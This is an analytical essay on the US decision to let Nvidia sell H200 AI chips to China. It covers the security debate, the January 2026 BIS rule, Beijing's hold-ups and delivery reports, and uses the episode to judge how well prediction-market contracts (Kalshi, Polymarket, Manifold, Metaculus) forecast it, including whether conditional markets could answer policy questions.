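Bloomberg cited a person familiar with the discussions as saying that Trump approved the H200 mainly because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. If so, a ban costs Nvidia a lot while denying China very little. Huang said in October that Nvidia's share of China's market for high-end chips had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Caixin Global's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip exports to China with 25% cut* (2025), and he valued the market at $50 billion that year.

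Some White House officials also thought the controls had largely failed. According to Albergotti, they believed that DeepSeek and Alibaba had built world-class models anyway, and that China's refusal of the H20 had given Huawei room to grow. They hoped the H200 would be good enough for Beijing to allow it in, so that Huawei would have to compete for customers.

The comparison with Huawei is weaker than it sounds because it is about systems, not chips. Huawei can make up for slower chips by linking more of them together. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* predicts that Huawei won't have a chip with nearly the H200's performance until the end of 2027, and Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) put the H200 at least a generation ahead of China's best technology. The Council on Foreign Relations says that Huawei can produce only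 a small fraction of the computing power Nvidia can in a year, and that the gap is widening. So even if Huawei can build a few systems that match Nvidia's, it can't supply the whole Chinese market with them.

Supporters of the sales could answer that this is why the US should sell now, while Nvidia still has the better product and Huawei needs the revenue to catch up. That works only if Chinese companies buy H200s instead of Huawei chips. Carnegie points out that Beijing had already signalled it would make companies keep using Huawei's products and let them use foreign chips to cover the shortfall. The Financial Times, cited by Axios, reported that regulators would ask H200 buyers to explain why domestic chips were not sufficient. Under such a policy, Huawei would lose few sales, and China would have the H200s as well as everything Huawei could make.

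David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who had backed the approval, was doubtful by December 12. "They're rejecting our chips," he said, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). A complete rejection would do little harm to American security but would defeat the purpose of the policy.

### China's shortage of computing power

The best evidence against the sales comes from Chinese executives. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, in Senate subcommittee testimony quoted by Albergotti, cited a Tencent vice-president who in May 2025 called limited computing resources the "most severe problem". DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips. Allen argued that without the controls, the first cluster of a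 million AI chips might well have been built in China. The executives' remarks are more convincing than that counterfactual because, although Chinese companies have a reason to complain about controls they want lifted, Tencent and DeepSeek are unlikely to advertise a weakness to their customers by choice.

The Institute for Progress estimated that with no US AI chip exports to China in 2026 and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China. B30A sales would cut that to less than four times, and in the most aggressive scenario, which included comparable chips from other US companies, China would gain slightly more than the United States. These estimates do not apply directly to the H200, which has about half the B30A's computing performance, and assuming no smuggling makes the ban look more effective than it would be.

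But enough H200s could have a similar effect. The Council on Foreign Relations thought Nvidia might export three million of them in 2026, roughly in line with China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. Together they would have the total processing performance (TPP) of about 1.6 million B30As. The Council argued that Chinese companies could train the most advanced models in data centers that combine large numbers of older chips, and start building data centers abroad that compete with American ones.

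Axios notes that China already has many Nvidia chips, including more than $1 billion worth from the black market. This is a weak argument for legal sales, since $1 billion is only 2% of Huang's estimate of the Chinese market.

There is less public evidence about military use. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump will allow Nvidia H200 chip sales to China* (2025), said AI chips had "the potential" to help China militarily. In April, officials had cited the risk of H20s ending up in a supercomputer. Nvidia answered that the Commerce Department would vet the buyers. Vetting can keep chips from being shipped to a known military supplier, but it does much less to control who uses a model that an approved company trains on them.

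Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts" and said the US was giving away its advantage. Carnegie agreed that the decision was baffling but thought it need not end American dominance, because how many chips China can buy matters far more than which ones. A contract on whether Trump had "approved" the H200 would have paid out the same whether the US licensed 10,000 chips, which would do little to relieve China's shortage, or three million, which would change the balance considerably.

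## From permission to delivery: the questions that followed in 2026

### The January rule

Trump's December post left the conditions for H200 sales open. BIS set them in its rule on case-by-case review, which took effect on January 15, 2026. Octagon AI (2026), a site with machine-written summaries of prediction markets, lists the main terms. An exporter must show that sales to China will not reduce the chip production capacity available to American customers. Chinese buyers must screen their own customers, and an independent third party in the US must test the chips. For each chip, exports to China cannot exceed half of US sales.

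The cap could greatly limit exports. The Council on Foreign Relations had thought Nvidia might export three million H200s in 2026, but to allow that many under the cap, American customers would have had to buy six million of a chip that was already a generation behind.

The testing requirement also gave the government a way to collect its 25%. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip sent to the US for testing counts as an import. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the government charges a 25% tariff on the chip before it continues to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports, so the tariff looks legally safer than the 15% share of H20 revenue. A court could still decide that a duty on chips that are only passing through amounts to an export tax.

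### Forecasts on Blackwell

BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips better than the H200. Metaculus' *Will any NVIDIA GPUs better than the H200 be allowed* asked whether the US would let such chips go to China before March 14, 2026. About 1,800 forecasters took part, and the question resolved No. Their forecasts can't be scored without a dated probability. The question was fairly easy once the rule was out, because a Yes would have needed another reversal within two months.

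Metaculus listed China's block on the H200 among the reasons to expect a No, which is debatable. Beijing's rejection of the H20 had been one of the White House's reasons for offering a better chip, so a rejection of the H200 could have pushed Washington toward offering Blackwell.

Manifold's traders were much less sure about Blackwell in December. On December 16, eight days after Trump's post, they put the chance that Nvidia would be permitted to sell Blackwell chips directly to China before May 2026 at 47%, a price listed beside Manifold's *Will China develop domestic GPU with comparable performance to NVIDIA H100*. Undated copies from that period show the same question at 35%, 44% and 11%. The 11% price is probably the most recent of the four, and if so, the December post did not cause the fall. The January rule is a more likely cause, along with the approaching deadline.

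The answer should be No. Nvidia had asked the administration to let it sell Blackwell in China but had not received approval, according to a Bloomberg report cited in November by EconoTimes' *Trump Says Nvidia Could Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (2026). If so, a 47% forecast would score 0.22, barely better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

In a Fox News interview in Shenzhen, described by EconoTimes, Trump said he might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, once newer chips had replaced it. His term ends in January 2029, about two years and two months after the interview, so the decision may fall to another president. Congress may also intervene. The AI Overwatch Act, sponsored by Republican senator Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would block Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months, and in November it was part of the negotiations over the annual defense bill. If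 it passes in December 2026, the minimum ban would end in mid-2028, before the earliest date Trump suggested.

Two other Manifold prices from December 2025 now look too high. Traders gave a 56% chance that Nvidia would be allowed to sell the B30A to China by 2027, and a 24% chance that it would resume selling its top chips there by April 1, 2027. The second question was still at 24% in May 2026. Nvidia has since introduced Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, so even the Blackwell sales Trump described would not involve its top chips.

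### China holds up the H200

The day after Trump's post, Trivium China's *China thinks twice about allowing imports of advanced Nvidia chips* (2025) predicted that Beijing was unlikely to let in H200s on a large scale. The H200 would help Chinese companies keep up with American models, but it would also slow their move to domestic chips. Trivium gave no probability, but the forecast has held up well.

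Reuters reported on January 14, a day before the US rule took effect, that Chinese customs was holding up H200s, according to All About Industries' *H200 in China*. Customers had reportedly ordered around two million of the chips. Some Chinese companies considered buying on the black market instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*.

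Other reports that winter, however, indicated that China would allow H200 imports. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* cites a January Reuters story that China had agreed to import several hundred thousand of the chips, with the first shipments meant for three internet companies. Wccftech describes a Reuters report that named DeepSeek, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent as the recipients and put the initial orders at more than 400,000 chips, subject to conditions from the Chinese authorities.

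The stories are compatible if Beijing had agreed in principle but customs had not cleared the chips. Huang said at the start of February that the Chinese government had not approved imports, according to a headline on the Metaculus page. A contract on whether China had "allowed" the H200 by the end of January would have led to a dispute over how it should resolve.

Huang told reporters on March 17 that Nvidia had US licenses to sell H200 chips to many customers in China, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026). He said the company also had purchase orders and was restarting production.

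### Ten buyers and a Polymarket deadline

Two months later, in mid-May, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese firms to buy the H200. TrendForce lists Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com among them, and says each could buy up to 75,000 chips, directly or through approved distributors such as Lenovo. That would allow up to about 750,000 chips in total, but none had arrived. Huang joined Trump's trip to China that week at the last minute.

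Polymarket had a contract on whether Trump would announce relief from AI export restrictions on China by May 22. It stood at 10 cents on May 18, days after the news of the ten buyers, according to Orrery's *Will Trump announce AI export restrictions relief for China?* Traders had put $19,700 into it by then.

The low price makes sense given the rules, which required Trump or his administration to announce "officially" that restrictions on AI chips, chipmaking equipment or related technology would be suspended, reduced or otherwise substantively relaxed. Negotiations and expressions of openness did not count. The announcement had to come after the market opened, but the relief could take effect at any time.

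The ten clearances failed this test because the public learned of them from Reuters' sources rather than an announcement. They also applied a policy that BIS had relaxed in January. A Yes holder could have argued that a license is an exemption from the restrictions, and that argument might have been worth making if Commerce had published the list of buyers.

Trump's trip was the more likely route to a Yes, since relief announced as part of a deal with China would have counted. Apparently none was announced. Around the deadline, No shares sold for 99.9 cents, and Struct reports a final volume of about $41,000 from 385 traders. If the answer was No, the May 18 price scores 0.01, and anyone who bought No at 90 cents that day made 11% in four days, before fees. At that price, traders evidently still saw some risk of an announcement.

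### One chip in mainland China

Kalshi's contract on the H200 covers the last step, physical delivery. It resolves Yes if a listed source, such as Nvidia, the Commerce Department or a major news outlet, confirms that at least one H200 reached mainland China after the contract opened and before January 1, 2027. Chips in Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan do not count until they move to the mainland.

Kalshi's published rules do not require the chip to be licensed. Read literally, the contract would pay out on a single smuggled chip if a listed source confirmed when it arrived. Chinese buyers were already getting H200s through the grey market before Trump approved the sales, according to a Reuters review (reproduced in LexisNexis' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips*) of more than 100 tenders and academic papers. A Yes on Kalshi could therefore be likely even if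 Trivium was right that Beijing would not allow large-scale imports.

| Date in 2026 | Price of Yes | Total traded |
|---|---|---|
| May 19, before the jump | 7% | not recorded |
| May 19, after the jump | 79% | not recorded |
| May 27 | 80% | $6,993 |
| June 3 | 65% | $5,340 |

Octagon AI's *Nvidia H200 chips delivered to China before 2027?* (2026) gives the May prices. ClearMarket's *Will Nvidia H200 chips be delivered to China before 2027?* gives the June price, which is the latest one with a date. Total trading volume cannot fall over time, so the two sites must count it differently.

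Octagon AI gives two incompatible accounts of the 72-point jump. It calls the move a direct reaction to the ten clearances, then says it found no news to explain the jump. The second account is more believable, because Reuters had reported the clearances five days earlier and the obstacle was in Beijing. On May 27 the contracts still open were worth only $1,268. In a market that small, one person buying the few Yes shares on offer could have moved the price from 7% to 79%.

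So neither number is very reliable. Octagon AI also describes a trader who switched to No because Nvidia's outlook assumed no data-center revenue from China. That reasoning makes sense for Nvidia's sales but is weak for this contract, because a company can leave a few thousand chips out of its forecast.

### Did any arrive?

On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that H200 shipments had begun but that the number was "very few", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that he was referring to mainland China and Hong Kong together, so his statement does not help resolve a contract that counts only one of them.

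By August 19, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Together, these shipments made up less than 3% of the 750,000 chips cleared in May. Beijing had told companies to keep most of their allotments in Hong Kong, where mainland engineers could use them remotely, as TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* explains. This arrangement would give China much of the computing power while still requiring its companies to fill their mainland data centers with domestic chips.

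The outcome of the bet depends on where those 20,000 chips are. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* does not settle this. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, gives better grounds for a Yes. A company would hardly need a Chinese import license for chips that stay in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border. James also writes that most of each company's allowance must stay outside the mainland, which implies that some of it may enter.

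So at least some H200s have very probably reached the mainland, though the reports do not state this as plainly as Kalshi's rules require. ClearMarket had given the contract a C for clarity, partly because it accepts several sources and doesn't explain what happens if they disagree. It is unclear whether Kalshi has settled the contract. If the answer is Yes, the 7% price from May scores 0.86 and the 65% price from June scores 0.12.

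In early November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. On November 17, Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ended October 25. That would be $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, far too little for an H200, so Nvidia had probably not yet sold most of the chips in Hong Kong.

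Kress also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why. Beijing's limits are an obvious reason, but US pressure had also increased. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that the US government had issued new export rules the day before. The halt has made a Yes on the Kalshi contract by the end of December much less likely, unless one of the earlier chips counts, in which case it makes no difference.

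### Five wordings, five answers

Someone who predicted in early December 2025 that "the H200 will be approved for China" could have been right or wrong depending on the contract's wording. The last column of the table shows how each wording would have resolved with a deadline of March 31, 2026.

| Wording | Date or status | Days after Trump's post | By March 31, 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump announces that Nvidia may sell it | December 8, 2025 | 0 | Yes |
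| BIS publishes a rule | In effect January 15, 2026 | 38 | Yes |
| BIS issues a license | By March 17, according to Huang | 99 at most | Yes |
| China allows imports | Case by case by August; large-scale imports still not approved in November | Disputed | Disputed |
| A chip is delivered | A few shipped by July 14; about 20,000 received by August 19 | 218 for the first official confirmation | No |

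A contract on licenses would have been the most awkward to trade because Commerce did not publish them. Huang said in March that Nvidia had licenses for many customers, but the press reported the clearances as new in May. Commerce gave Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status, so members of the committee that questioned Kessler could know more than traders relying on public reports. Kalshi bars people with material non-public information from trading its H200 contract.

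The lawmakers also had little reason to consult a market. AsiaOne's account of the July hearing does not mention market prices. It reports that Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip". He objected to the policy, and a better estimate of when the chips would arrive would not have answered that objection.

### The questions that markets skip

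Traders bet far more money on Nvidia's chief executive than on its exports. Huang resigned in November 2026 amid allegations about his private life and returned on November 23. *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang’s odds of returning at 11% on Sunday* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that more than $11 million was traded on three contracts about his return. That is over 1,500 times the highest recorded total for the H200 contract. Despite the heavy trading, the price was only 11% the night before he came back.

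Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had complained about this imbalance early in the year. Prediction markets had grown from millions to billions of dollars in monthly volume, but sports made up 81% of the volume on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket. He had expected markets on world events to change how society thinks, but didn't feel that they had. One of his explanations was that there were no markets on the questions that important disagreements depend on, including the one about chip sales and the AI race.

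He concedes that some of these questions are hard to resolve, take years or depend on a choice nobody has made yet; the chip question has all three problems.

Alexander prefers to address such questions with a pair of conditional markets. One would give the chance that China leads in AI by some date if the US allows the sales, and the other the chance if it does not. The difference between the two prices should show the effect of selling, but it can also reflect the reasons for the decision. Suppose, for example, that Huawei's chips are equally likely to turn out strong or weak, and that Washington is more willing to sell if they are strong.

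| | Huawei strong | Huawei weak |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the US allows sales | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that China leads, with sales | 35% | 15% |
| Chance that China leads, without sales | 30% | 10% |

Selling adds five points whether Huawei is strong or weak. The market conditional on sales would be at 31% (0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 15), and the market conditional on no sales would be at 14% (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10). The 17-point gap is more than three times the real effect because sales mostly happen when Huawei is strong and China is doing well anyway.

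Alexander suggests a second pair of markets, in which people bet on what the first two prices will be the day before the decision. By then everyone should know how good Huawei's chips are, so the first pair will be priced at either 35% and 30% or 15% and 10%. Averaged over both cases, the second pair would be priced at 25% and 20%, which gives the correct gap of five points.

He designed this for elections, which have fixed dates. Trump approved the H200 in an unscheduled post, so traders could not have known which day was the day before the decision. The method also fails if the president acts on something traders do not know, such as a classified estimate of Huawei's output.
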